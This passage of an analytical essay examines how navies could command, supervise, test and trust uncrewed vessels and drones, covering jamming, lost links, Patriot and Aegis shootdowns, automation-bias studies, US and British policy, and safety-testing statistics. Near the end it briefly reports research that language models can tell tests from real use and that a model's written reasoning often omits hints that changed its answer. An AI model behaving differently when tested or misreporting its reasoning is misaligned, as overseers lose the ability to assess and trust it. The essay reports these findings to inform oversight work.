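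Shafley's article praises Nimitz's instruction before Midway as a model of clarity, five sentences that left no doubt, but summarises it as telling his commanders to "avoid attack unless you know you can win". Nimitz asked for a good prospect of doing greater damage, which is less than certainty of winning. A commander who followed Shafley's version might have kept his carriers out of the battle. If an experienced captain with decades to think about it can read too much caution into one of the most admired orders in naval history, clear writing will not fully prevent misreading.

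Captains also misread a commander's intent, but their mistakes are easier for an admiral to handle than a machine's. She has served with her captains, so she can often guess which of them will be too bold and which will wait for orders. They tend to misread different things, and one may question what another has accepted. They also share so much background with her that their errors usually fall within a narrow range. A captain might follow a convoy too closely, but would be very unlikely to turn away from people in the water to avoid being detected. If autonomous software made that mistake, every vessel running it would do the same, and each would report that the mission was going well.

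Shared software does let a navy correct every vessel at once. The navy could keep standing orders for all its uncrewed vessels, as the destroyer's captain does for her watch officers, and add to them whenever an exercise or accident reveals an unwritten assumption. Helping people in the water would be an obvious early entry. The admiral's order could then stay short, as Shafley wants. But each new entry can conflict with older ones, and as the list grows, commanders will find it harder to know how the vessels they send to sea will behave.

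## Supervising from a distance, and losing the link

Under supervised autonomy, if an admiral's order has gaps, the admiral can still watch the vessel carry it out and step in when something goes wrong. The US and Australian navies have long run crewed ships in a similar way, but some of the reasons it works between people don't apply to software.

### Command by negation

Under command by negation, which Australians call command by veto, a subordinate acts unless the senior objects. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, traces the practice to between the Second World War and the 1950s. Until then, a captain could follow a battle from the bridge and sleep in a cabin a few metres away. Radar produced more information than anyone could put together on a bridge, and aircraft and guided weapons left less time to use it. No captain could stay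 awake and informed round the clock, so captains began to let trained officers make some decisions for them, mostly about weapons.

The captain sets limits on what each officer may decide. For example, an officer might answer a foreign warship's radio challenge with an approved reply and tell the captain immediately afterwards. Captains keep a few decisions for themselves, such as launching cruise missiles at targets on land. They mostly delegate defensive and routine actions, and they remain accountable for all of them.

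An officer can also announce what he intends to do and treat the captain's silence as approval. This works because they have trained together and read situations in much the same way, and because she is in the room or on the same radio circuit and will hear him. He also knows her well enough to recognise when something is odd enough to ask about first.

Schaub (2017), in *Mission Command and the United States Navy*, disputes the official view that command by negation is just the Navy's name for mission command. Schaub, a US Army major who wrote the paper as a student at the Naval War College, argues that the Navy's version depends on constant communication, because a senior must know what is happening to overrule anyone, whereas mission command assumes that contact will often fail. He also thinks that a senior who is always ready to overrule people discourages them from acting. That seems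 less convincing, since the subordinate doesn't need permission. But his point about communication matters for uncrewed vessels. If a navy has only practised supervising them over a good link, it could discover the first time an enemy jams that link that it has delegated far more than it meant to.

### What silence means

Suppose a USV reports that it will leave its station in ten minutes unless its supervisor objects, and it receives no reply. She may have agreed, but the enemy may also have jammed her objection, the report may never have reached her, or her ship may have sunk. An officer in the same room could check by looking at her.

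Suppose the supervisor would object to one in ten of the actions the vessel announces, and the link works 95% of the time. The vessel then receives no objection in 90.5% of cases. In 85.5% she has approved, and in the other 5% the link has failed. She would have objected to a tenth of that 5%, so she would have forbidden only about 0.6% of the actions that go ahead. If jamming reduces the link to working 40% of the time, that share rises to about 6%. With no supervisor, it would be 10%.

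Real jamming could be worse than this, because an enemy can choose when to jam. An enemy who wants the vessel to leave its station can start jamming as soon as it announces that it is about to leave.

The vessel could instead wait for an explicit yes, but then the enemy could stop it from acting by jamming the link. The better rule depends on whether a wrong action or a wrong delay would do more harm, so a commander might accept silence as approval for a change of course but not for firing a missile. A regular signal between vessel and supervisor would help distinguish silence that means approval from silence caused by jamming, though the enemy could use the vessel's transmissions to find it.

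Designers also have to decide when the software should report to its supervisor. If ten vessels each report an action every five minutes, their supervisor has 30 seconds for each report, and she will probably stop reading them carefully. If the vessels report only what their designers thought important, they may leave out something she would have wanted to know.

### Patriot and Aegis

For decades, the US armed forces have supervised machines that can fire by themselves. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Navy's Aegis with the Army's Patriot, a land-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Both can either recommend a target or fire unless a person stops them. The Army encouraged its crews to rely on the machine, while the Navy encouraged its crews to rely on their own judgment.

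John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a Cold War system built to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and contacts are easier to confuse. Hawley's early studies suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews needed it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to manage each step. The Army was very pleased with Patriot's performance, though critics disputed how many Scuds it had hit. By 2002, official guidance had made automatic engagement the default.

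During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire at such a missile in self-defence.

After that, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so it could not fire. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. Because the batteries under the battalion's command were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the F-18 instead.

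A human gun crew would probably have understood that order as the officer meant it. Because of the safeguard that commanders had added after the Tornado, it had the effect of an order to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, who had not stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this unfair, because in both incidents the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

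The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. According to Kahn and colleagues, the board blamed a series of human and machine failures, and found that Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software did not suit the mission. The Army's inquiry criticised training that taught rote drills at the expense of judgment. Hawley adds that the Army had reduced the training and experience of its crews after 1991.

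In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. Requiring human approval therefore gave little protection by itself. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

He also doubts that training could solve the whole problem. Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, had asked how crews could be alert at the right moment in "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very bad at this kind of watching and can't reasonably be expected to do it reliably. He still supports automatic fire against a mass missile attack, in which a crew that checked everything would fall behind.

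After the F-18 was shot down, the Air Force went to the other extreme and forbade Patriot units to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask, so the order largely took Patriot out of the war, though luckily there were no more missiles to intercept.

On Aegis ships, several trained sailors work on identifying each contact even when the system could do it alone. A 1991 Navy training manual warned them that the IFF equipment might be faulty and advised sending aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply. If time was short, however, they were to assume the contact was an enemy. In 2024 the Gettysburg's crew forgot the warning about faulty equipment and in effect followed the instruction to assume the contact was an enemy.

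The Navy's approach did not prevent that shootdown or the one by the Vincennes, whose crew misreported an altitude that Aegis had measured correctly. It is hard to tell from these records which approach is safer, because Patriot crews were defending against ballistic missiles with friendly aircraft overhead, and Aegis crews mostly faced other threats. The records suggest that each service's training influenced the kinds of mistakes its crews made.

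### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured how readily future officers accept a machine's mistakes. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

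Each person looked at ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the advice to either an algorithm or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. About half of the advice was wrong.

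On the easier pictures, where people could check the advice themselves, cadets gave a wrong answer by following the algorithm in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These figures seem to include trials with correct advice. For trials with wrong advice only, the study's statistical model gives about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

The cadets also responded more to the likely quality of the advice. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was supposedly well tested and in 4.6% when it was not, while the public made almost no distinction. Neither group distinguished much between the algorithm and the analyst, so the experiment may mostly have measured how people respond to advice of any kind.

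Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not help them accept good advice. I doubt these figures measure rejection. Only about half of the advice was correct, so rejecting correct advice in 44% of all trials would mean rejecting nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The number of trials in the analysis is about what I would expect if the analysis included people who already agreed with the advice and so had no reason to change their answer. Cadets had scored 77% in practice, so many of their first answers were probably right.

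The public scored only 52% in practice, barely better than guessing, which gave them good reason to take advice. The difference in following bad advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. But the two groups took the test three years apart, and many people first used an AI chatbot in that time. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove military training made the difference.

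A larger limitation is that the experiment tested only whether people accept bad advice, not whether they notice a problem when the machine raises no alarm, which is most of what a USV's supervisor has to do. Earlier research cited in the paper found that people make more of these mistakes when automation is consistently accurate. If a vessel announces 20 decisions a day and one in a thousand is bad, its supervisor will see a bad one about every 50 days. The cadets spent about 12 minutes on a survey in which the advice was wrong half the time, so they had no chance to become complacent.

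### Working with several programs at once

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory has tried giving officers a team of software agents. *Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (Cooke and Tate, 2023) describes trials in a simulated operations room, where each agent had its own job, such as planning the ship's route, managing its engines or recommending how to deal with threats. Military advisers played the captain and other officers of a ship sent to gather information about a blockade. In the final trial, they used the agents both as separate aids and as a network that shared information and tasks.

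The officers felt less rushed when the agents were networked. But in the planning and transit phases they knew less about what was going on and were less inclined to trust the agents. The lower time pressure and lower awareness could have the same cause, since an officer who leaves a plan to software has less to do and learns less about the plan. Cooke and Tate call the results only "indicative". They had few officers, five runs and little time for training, and the order of the runs may have affected the answers.

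In the first two trials, officers kept asking each other aloud whether the system was doing what they had told it to, because many automatic processes gave little confirmation. The developers built a display to provide that confirmation, but the servers could not run it alongside everything else in the final trial. Such a display would matter more to someone supervising vessels hundreds of miles away, who has no colleague across the room to ask.

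The agents also had no single source for the mission's priorities, so some had to infer them from other information. One agent compared events with the mission's aims and raised an alert when they diverged, which is close to what a good subordinate does in command by negation. But it could only compare events with aims that somebody had given it.

### When the link fails

A vessel first has to decide whether it has lost contact, since radio links often drop out temporarily. If it has ten ordinary outages a day, with exponentially distributed lengths averaging five minutes, about 14% will last more than ten minutes and 0.25% will last more than thirty. A vessel that treats ten minutes of silence as a lost link will do so by mistake more than once a day. With a thirty-minute limit, it will make this mistake only about once every 40 days, but it will also continue as normal for the first half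 hour of a real emergency.

After that it can return to base, loiter, continue its mission, or act under authority that its commander gave it in advance.

Returning is easy to predict and usually saves the vessel, which makes it attractive in peacetime. In war, an enemy could send a whole fleet of USVs home with a jammer, and would not need to jam all the time. A vessel that turns for home during an hour of jamming needs another hour to get back to its station, so jamming every other hour would keep it from ever spending time there. The enemy could also follow the vessel or wait for it along the route.

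Loitering keeps the vessel near its task and gives the link time to recover. But a vessel circling in one place is easy to find and board, and it may lose whatever it was following. If a USV shadowing a 12-knot convoy waits for six hours, the convoy will be 72 miles further on, and at 25 knots the USV will need another five and a half hours to catch up.

If the vessel continues its mission after losing the link, the enemy gains much less by jamming. This seems the best choice for a surveillance patrol, where the vessel is mostly doing harmless things. It is much more dangerous for an attack, because no one can tell the vessel that a ceasefire has begun or that a hospital ship has moved into the area.

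A commander can authorize a vessel in advance to do more once it loses the link, such as choosing a new target. But if losing the link gives the vessel permission to fire, an enemy can jam the link to provoke an incident or make the vessel waste missiles on decoys. If losing the link removes that permission, the enemy can use jamming to stop the vessel from firing. The commander can reduce this problem by tying permission to something the vessel can observe itself. "Fire if a missile is approaching the ship you are guarding" is harder to trigger by jamming than "fire if you have heard nothing for an hour", although the enemy could still try to fake the missile.

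A vessel can use more than one rule. For instance, it could keep following the convoy for twelve hours with its weapons locked, then go to one of several agreed meeting points, chosen at random so that nobody would know where to wait for it. A backup communications link like Seahawk's helps against faults and against an enemy who can jam only one link.

### When the controlling ship sinks

The link may also fail because the supervisor is dead. *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats* (Seck, 2026) reports that key questions remain about how the US Navy plans to use its USVs. One is Shephard's question of who takes command when the controlling ship sinks.

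Going home may not be possible. Shephard quotes Admiral Caudle as saying that American drones would have to cross 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific. A vessel that only just met the Navy's 2,500-mile requirement for medium USVs would run out of fuel halfway.

When a captain dies, the next officer aboard takes over, and everyone can see why. A USV that loses contact with its supervisor's ship cannot easily tell whether the ship has been sunk or jammed. If it accepts a new commander too soon, two people may give it different orders when the jamming stops. One remedy, already used in computer networks, is to let authority expire. The supervisor renews her command every hour, say, and if she fails to, the vessel accepts orders from the next ship on a list. If she is alive but jammed, she will know from the clock that she is no longer in charge. But the vessel may have no commander for up to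 an hour, and it needs secret codes to recognise the new one. An enemy who captured another USV from the same group might find those codes aboard.

Submarines are the older precedent. Radio works badly under water and transmitting can reveal a submarine's position, so navies have always had to let submarine captains decide alone. In the First World War, Lieutenant Henry Stoker of the Australian submarine AE2 had orders to pass through the Dardanelles, sink any minelayers he saw, and then "run amok" among Turkish shipping in the Sea of Marmara. He had little military intelligence and had to decide for himself how to carry out that last order. According to *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, he achieved what his superiors intended.

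The precedent shows that a navy can give a vessel a broad purpose, send it out of contact, and get good results. But Stoker's orders could be that short because he was aboard to interpret them. USVs could easily copy submarines' practice of listening for messages without answering. An admiral could then recall a vessel or tell it who now commands it without the vessel revealing its position by replying, though she would not know whether it had received the message.

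### Uncrewed wingmen

The US Air Force is trying a similar arrangement at much closer range. In October 2026 it announced that an F-22 fighter pilot had directed an uncrewed FQ-44, made by Anduril, while both aircraft were in the air. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes the pilot as a "quarterback" who gave the drone high-level directives. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) calls the test a demonstration of "airborne tactical control". F-22s will be the first aircraft to lead such drones, which the Air Force calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, according to *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026).

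The drones have also begun to work together. In November, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that several had flown in formation for the first time and carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, using Shield AI's software. The Air Force planned to include them in Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed aircraft, according to *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026).

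A flight leader close to his wingmen has a better link than an admiral a thousand miles from her USVs, because radio signals weaken with the square of distance. If the leader is 5 miles from a drone and an equally powerful jammer is 100 miles away, the leader's signal reaches the drone 400 times stronger than the jammer's. If the leader is 50 miles away, it is only four times stronger. But one reason to have uncrewed wingmen is to send them ahead into danger, and the leader's signal advantage shrinks as they move away from him.

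The leader also has much less attention to spare than an admiral. An F-22 has one seat, and its pilot is already flying, watching for missiles and deciding whether to press on. Software can easily track a drone's fuel and report when the drone must turn back, as a human wingman would. It is less likely to detect that the leader has misunderstood the situation and warn him. If he has to approve the drones' targets during a fight, he will have a few seconds for each, like a Patriot crew, while also trying to stay alive. A test with one pilot and one drone shows little about how well he would do this with four.

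If an enemy shoots the leader down, his drones will have perhaps an hour of fuel left, so they give up less by going home than a vessel on a month-long patrol would. Another crewed fighter may also be near enough to take them over. But the drones may be in the middle of an attack, with a second pilot relying on them to draw some of the enemy's missiles. If they turned for home as soon as they lost their leader, that pilot would have to face the missiles alone.

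## Testing whether the system will decide as the commander intends

A pilot who will rely on those drones has to decide before take-off how far to trust them, and an admiral has to decide the same about a vessel that will sail out of radio range. Both need assurance, meaning evidence and argument that a system will behave acceptably in the conditions where it will be used. Navies have gathered similar evidence about people for centuries, mostly by watching them.

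### How a navy comes to trust a captain

An American officer normally serves for more than fifteen years before commanding a destroyer. Senior officers watch her on the bridge, examine her on navigation and engineering, and put her through exercises with deliberate failures. Britain's Royal Navy tests prospective submarine commanders on a particularly hard course nicknamed Perisher. The candidate commands a submarine at periscope depth while surface ships charge at it, and must work out when to go deep. An experienced officer called Teacher independently tracks the time left to dive and takes over if the candidate waits too long. Candidates who fail never serve in submarines again.

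A navy may see an officer make only a few dozen really hard decisions before giving her a ship, which is thin statistical evidence, and the captains of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg had both come through the American system. The navy also relies on the assumption that other people reason much as we do. If an officer dealt sensibly with a fishing fleet and an engine fire, she will probably deal sensibly with an unexpected lifeboat, because all three decisions depend on the same understanding of ships and people. There is much less reason to make that inference about software, since an autonomous vessel could pass every test on the collision regulations and still leave fishermen to drown.

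The examinations and exercises used to assess officers also work for software, with some advantages. A program can repeat one exercise ten thousand times with a single detail changed each time, and one copy's good record applies to every identical copy. Years of observed service are less reliable evidence for software than for officers, because an update can change a vessel's decision-making overnight, while officers change slowly and around people who know them.

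### The American directive

The main US policy on weapons that choose their own targets is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), covers such weapons from design to use. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, annotated the current version section by section in *NOTEWORTHY*.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once an operator has activated it. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate", but it is more specific about testing. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures.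 The weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or request further instructions. The 2012 version required testing to "ensure" these things. The current standard is weaker but reflects more accurately what tests can show.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Someone must also monitor it while it is in service. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews.

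The directive does not apply to unarmed vessels, so it does not cover the patrol boat shadowing the convoy. A supervised weapon that defends an uncrewed vessel against missiles or other equipment needs no senior review either. Scharre notes that the Pentagon could therefore put something like Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without special approval. But the directive's glossary counts a weapon as supervised only if an operator can step in and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, so a vessel that keeps firing after losing its link would not seem to qualify.

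The wording of an order can also determine how the directive classifies a weapon. If an operator selects a particular flotilla and the weapon attacks only those ships, the weapon is semi-autonomous and does not need senior review. If the order names a class of destroyer and the software finds one, the weapon is autonomous, because a type of target does not count as a specific group.

Few weapons seem to have gone through this process in its early years. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen of CNA, a research centre that works for the Navy, wrote in December 2021 that nobody had yet put forward a weapon that needed review.

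The directive may have changed since, in which case some of the details above will be out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. In July, while the update was still pending, Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) argued for amending the directive's definitions rather than starting again.

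The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing military AI. It defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, while robustness includes holding up outside the conditions the designers intended. A navy can measure reliability by running enough trials, but robustness is much harder to measure because someone has to choose which unintended conditions to test.

Congress may write parts of the directive into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee voted in June to codify the review process, set testing criteria, require records of how a system selects its targets, and create a central store of failures and near misses. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging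 Congress to include such rules in the annual defence bill.

### The British approach

Britain's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean a person watching in real time or setting limits in advance. Although the two countries word their policies differently, neither requires a person to approve every shot.

In 2024 Britain's Ministry of Defence published a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, that applies to all of its AI and not only to weapons, so it would cover an unarmed patrol vessel. British defence projects must also produce a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated place. Gaps are easier to see in such an argument than in a set of test results. For the patrol vessel, the claim might be that it will not collide with anyone,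 and the argument would have to cover radar faults, fog and ships that ignore the navigation rules.

People can also write a safety case badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the accident, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people writing it already assumed that the Nimrod was safe. People writing a safety case for software that has behaved well for a year could easily make the same mistake.

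### What a clean record proves

Suppose a program has completed n trials without a mistake, and each trial is independent of the others. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

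By the rule of three, a system that completes 30 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 10%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 in total if one fails. One vessel running one trial a day would need more than eight years to complete 3,000. Ten vessels would need ten months, provided the software did not change during that time.

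Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 may not be good enough. A vessel that makes 20 decisions a day makes 500 in 25 days, and the chance of at least one error among them is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. Thirty such vessels would make an error about every 40 hours on average. Whether this matters depends on the decisions. Turning too early to avoid a fishing boat wastes a few minutes, but a wrong decision to fire could kill everyone aboard an airliner.

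Trials are also rarely independent, because testers usually write a set of situations and then vary each one a little. Suppose 3,000 trials consist of 100 situations with 30 variations each, and the correlation between results from the same situation is 0.5. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.5, or 15.5. The 3,000 trials are then equivalent to about 194 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 1.5%.

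### An enemy who chooses the situations

The rule of three assumes that the trials come from the same mix of situations as real operations. That is reasonable for weather, but an enemy picks situations after studying the vessel. If a program handles 999 situations in 1,000 perfectly and always fails in the other one, it fails 0.1% of the time in a random test but 100% of the time against an enemy who can create that situation whenever he likes.

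A milder version of this appeared in the ship simulations by Krasowski and colleagues. When the program steered both vessels, there were no collisions in 2,000 runs, which by the rule of three would put the collision rate below 0.15%. When one vessel in each pair followed a fixed path and ignored the other, the rate was at least 2.8%, although that vessel was not trying to cause a collision.

US Senator Gallego (2026) raised the military form of this problem in a June letter asking the Pentagon how it was balancing rapid adoption against the danger that foreign adversaries would manipulate these weapons specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths. An enemy might gain more by making a USV sink a neutral ferry than by sinking the USV.

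Testers can hire people to play the enemy and reward them for every failure they cause. Any failure they find is definite, and engineers can usually fix it. If they find none, how much that shows depends on their skill, the time they had and their knowledge of the software. Reporting, for example, that six skilled people found no failures in three months is better than turning that result into a percentage. A real enemy will have more time and, after the first engagement, will have seen the vessel fight.

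Language models add another difficulty because they may detect that they are being tested and behave differently. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance, although people did better. A captain also knows when she is in an exercise, but her superiors have other ways of learning what she is like.

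### Checking the orders, simulating and going to sea

Logical checks come first because they take little effort. Software such as the Mission Execution Ontology can confirm that every outcome in a set of orders has a defined next step and that no two instructions conflict. This is the only kind of evidence here that can cover every case, but it covers each case only as someone has described it. For example, a proof that the vessel will stay ten miles from any warship does not cover a warship that the vessel has misclassified as a trawler.

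Simulation can produce the thousands of trials needed for statistical confidence, including ones too dangerous to stage. It is best at finding failures, because a search program can concentrate on the situations that come closest to disaster. It is weaker as proof of safety, because it tests the system only in the simulator's version of the world. If the simulator's designers modelled radar errors as random, but the real errors are all in the same direction in heavy rain, a million runs without a failure will not reveal the problem.

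Sea trials test the system with real radar, real sea conditions and real equipment faults, such as a clogged pump, and they show whether the simulator was accurate. The navy can usefully repeat a few hundred simulated encounters at sea and compare the results to judge how far to trust the other simulated results. But trials are slow and expensive, and the safety rules that protect the other vessels taking part also prevent the navy from testing the most dangerous situations.

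### Handing over to a simpler controller

Since nobody can test a complicated program in every situation, engineers sometimes put a simple one beside it. The complicated program steers, but a monitor switches control to the simple one if the vessel is about to reach a state from which the simple program could no longer keep it safe. Teacher takes over from a student on the Perisher course in much the same way. The computer scientist Lui Sha developed this software design in the 1990s under the name Simplex. Engineers using it have to prove only the monitor and the simple program correct.

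If a USV is heading towards an obstacle at 25 knots, or about 12.9 metres a second, and the simple program can only stop it, a deceleration of 0.1 metres per second squared gives a stopping distance of v² / 2a, or about 830 metres. A five-second delay while the sensors and engines respond increases this to roughly 890 metres. The monitor must therefore take over before the clear water ahead falls below 890 metres, even if the main program plans to turn. A larger margin is safer but will interrupt more good manoeuvres.

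The US Air Force has shown that this can work. Its F-16s carry a system that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. At the last moment it takes control from the pilot, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots since 2014, most of whom had blacked out or lost track of where they were. Pilots accept it partly because it rarely interferes.

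The method works only if there is a safe action to fall back on. An aircraft near the ground can climb. A vessel in traffic can often stop, but stopping in a minefield or under attack may put it in more danger. With weapons, the usual fallback is to hold fire, as in the directive's rule about breaking off or asking the operator. That is acceptable when only the USV is at risk. When it is guarding a carrier, holding fire may let a missile through, and no simple program can determine whether wrongly firing or wrongly holding fire would be worse. A monitor that uses the same chart or radar as the main program will also miss the same hazards. Even a monitor that reliably prevents groundings cannot check whether the admiral wanted the USV to follow the tankers.

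### Noticing unfamiliar conditions

A program that learned from examples may do badly in conditions unlike those examples. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group in Washington, notes that a model trained on aerial pictures of Houston would do poorly on pictures of Germany or Russia. ARI's main worry is that such a model gives wrong answers with the same confidence as right ones. A vessel that could detect unfamiliar conditions could slow down, request help or hand over to the simpler controller.

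*Digital Twin-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (Isaku, Sartaj and Ali, 2025) describes such a detector for ship motion. One neural network uses the past minute of a vessel's movements and controls to predict the next minute. A second network compresses the predicted movements and rebuilds them. It is trained only on normal voyages, so it rebuilds normal movements accurately and strange ones badly, and a large difference between the predicted and rebuilt movements triggers an alarm. The detector can therefore be trained without examples of the faults it is meant to catch.

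Isaku and colleagues tested it in simulation on five vessels, from a container ship to a small underwater vehicle, with faulty sensors, shifted rudder angles and sudden currents. The best scores on their two measures of accuracy reached 99%, which is encouraging for those disturbances. But a detector that checks every second and wrongly flags 1% of normal moments would raise 36 false alarms an hour. Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring an alarm to last several seconds, but this delays the warning, and there is little time to spare. A vessel at 25 knots covers about 770 metres in one minute, slightly less than the stopping distance worked out above.

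The detector also responds only to unusual motion. The sinking fishing boat would not have set it off, because the patrol vessel was steering normally and the sea was calm. The situation that night was unfamiliar because of its meaning, and detecting that would require some information about which situations the admiral had considered when she wrote the order.

### Decision logs

A log records what the vessel sensed, what it inferred, which actions it considered and which it took. Investigators would have understood much less about the Vincennes without the data Aegis recorded. Logs also record near misses. If these are thirty times as common as accidents, a fleet that studies them can expect to learn of a weakness in a thirtieth of the time it would take if it relied on accidents alone. This is the best argument for the incident repository in the Senate bill.

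A log is evidence of past decisions, and it is lost if the vessel sinks before sending a copy. The reasons recorded in it may also be unreliable. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions they gave to language models. When a hint changed the answer of the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Navies should treat a language model's account of its own decision roughly as they treat a captain's at an inquiry, by considering it and comparing it with the radar recording.

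### In the Moment

All of these methods require someone to define what counts as a failure. A collision is easy to recognise, but two good captains may disagree about whether to stay with a crippled tanker. In 2022 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, began a programme called In the Moment to deal with such decisions. DARPA chose battlefield medicine, where a medic who cannot treat everyone at once must decide whom to treat first, and trusted experts often disagree.

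Researchers in the programme measure trust by willingness to delegate and do not look for one correct answer. They first give trusted people a series of scenarios and use their choices to estimate traits, such as how much risk they accept. They then adjust a program to match a chosen person's traits. Finally, they show medical professionals decisions made by people, matched programs and unmatched programs, without identifying the source, and ask which decision-maker they would put in charge. Hiding the source usefully separates opinions about the decisions from opinions about machines.

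In 2024 Brian Hu and colleagues at Kitware, one of the companies in the programme, published a set of 62 triage scenarios covering six traits, including fairness and risk aversion. They found that written instructions could shift a language model's choices towards a chosen trait without retraining. In 2025 Kitware followed with ALIGN, software for adjusting models to such traits, and tried it on triage and on opinion surveys.

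With 62 scenarios and six traits there are about ten for each trait. A model that matched its target on all ten could still, at the 95% bound, disagree with it in about a quarter of similar cases. Agreement can also arise by chance. Suppose two captains agree on 70% of missions, and each sends the boat half the time. They would agree on half of the missions by tossing coins. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

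κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two decision-makers agree beyond what chance would produce. If they agree 70% of the time and chance alone would produce 50% agreement, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. If a captain decides to stay in port 90% of the time, a program that always stays in port agrees with her 90% of the time, but its kappa is zero. A fair target for a program would be to agree with an admiral's captains about as well as they agree with one another.

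A navy could use this method with missions in place of patients. But a program matched to a trusted officer could also copy her weaknesses and put them on every vessel. Triage also doesn't test how the program handles an enemy, who, unlike a patient, could change his behavior to exploit its habits.

### Air Combat Evolution

DARPA had already tried to measure trust in a faster setting. Air Combat Evolution, which began in 2019, used dogfighting to test whether pilots would leave close combat to software while they managed the wider battle. In August 2020, eight teams entered programs in a simulated contest. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none. The program was given its opponent's exact position, which no real fighter has. It also favoured head-on gun attacks, which safety rules forbid in training because the aircraft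 pass so close, and which a flight leader might not have wanted from a wingman.

Researchers at the University of Iowa used a small jet trainer to study pilots' trust in autonomous software. A pilot in the back seat worked on a battle-management task during a simulated dogfight while the researchers recorded where he looked and how his body responded. A pilot who kept glancing up to check on the software did not yet trust it, even if he said otherwise on a questionnaire. However, this measure cannot distinguish a pilot who trusts the software for good reasons from one who has stopped paying attention.

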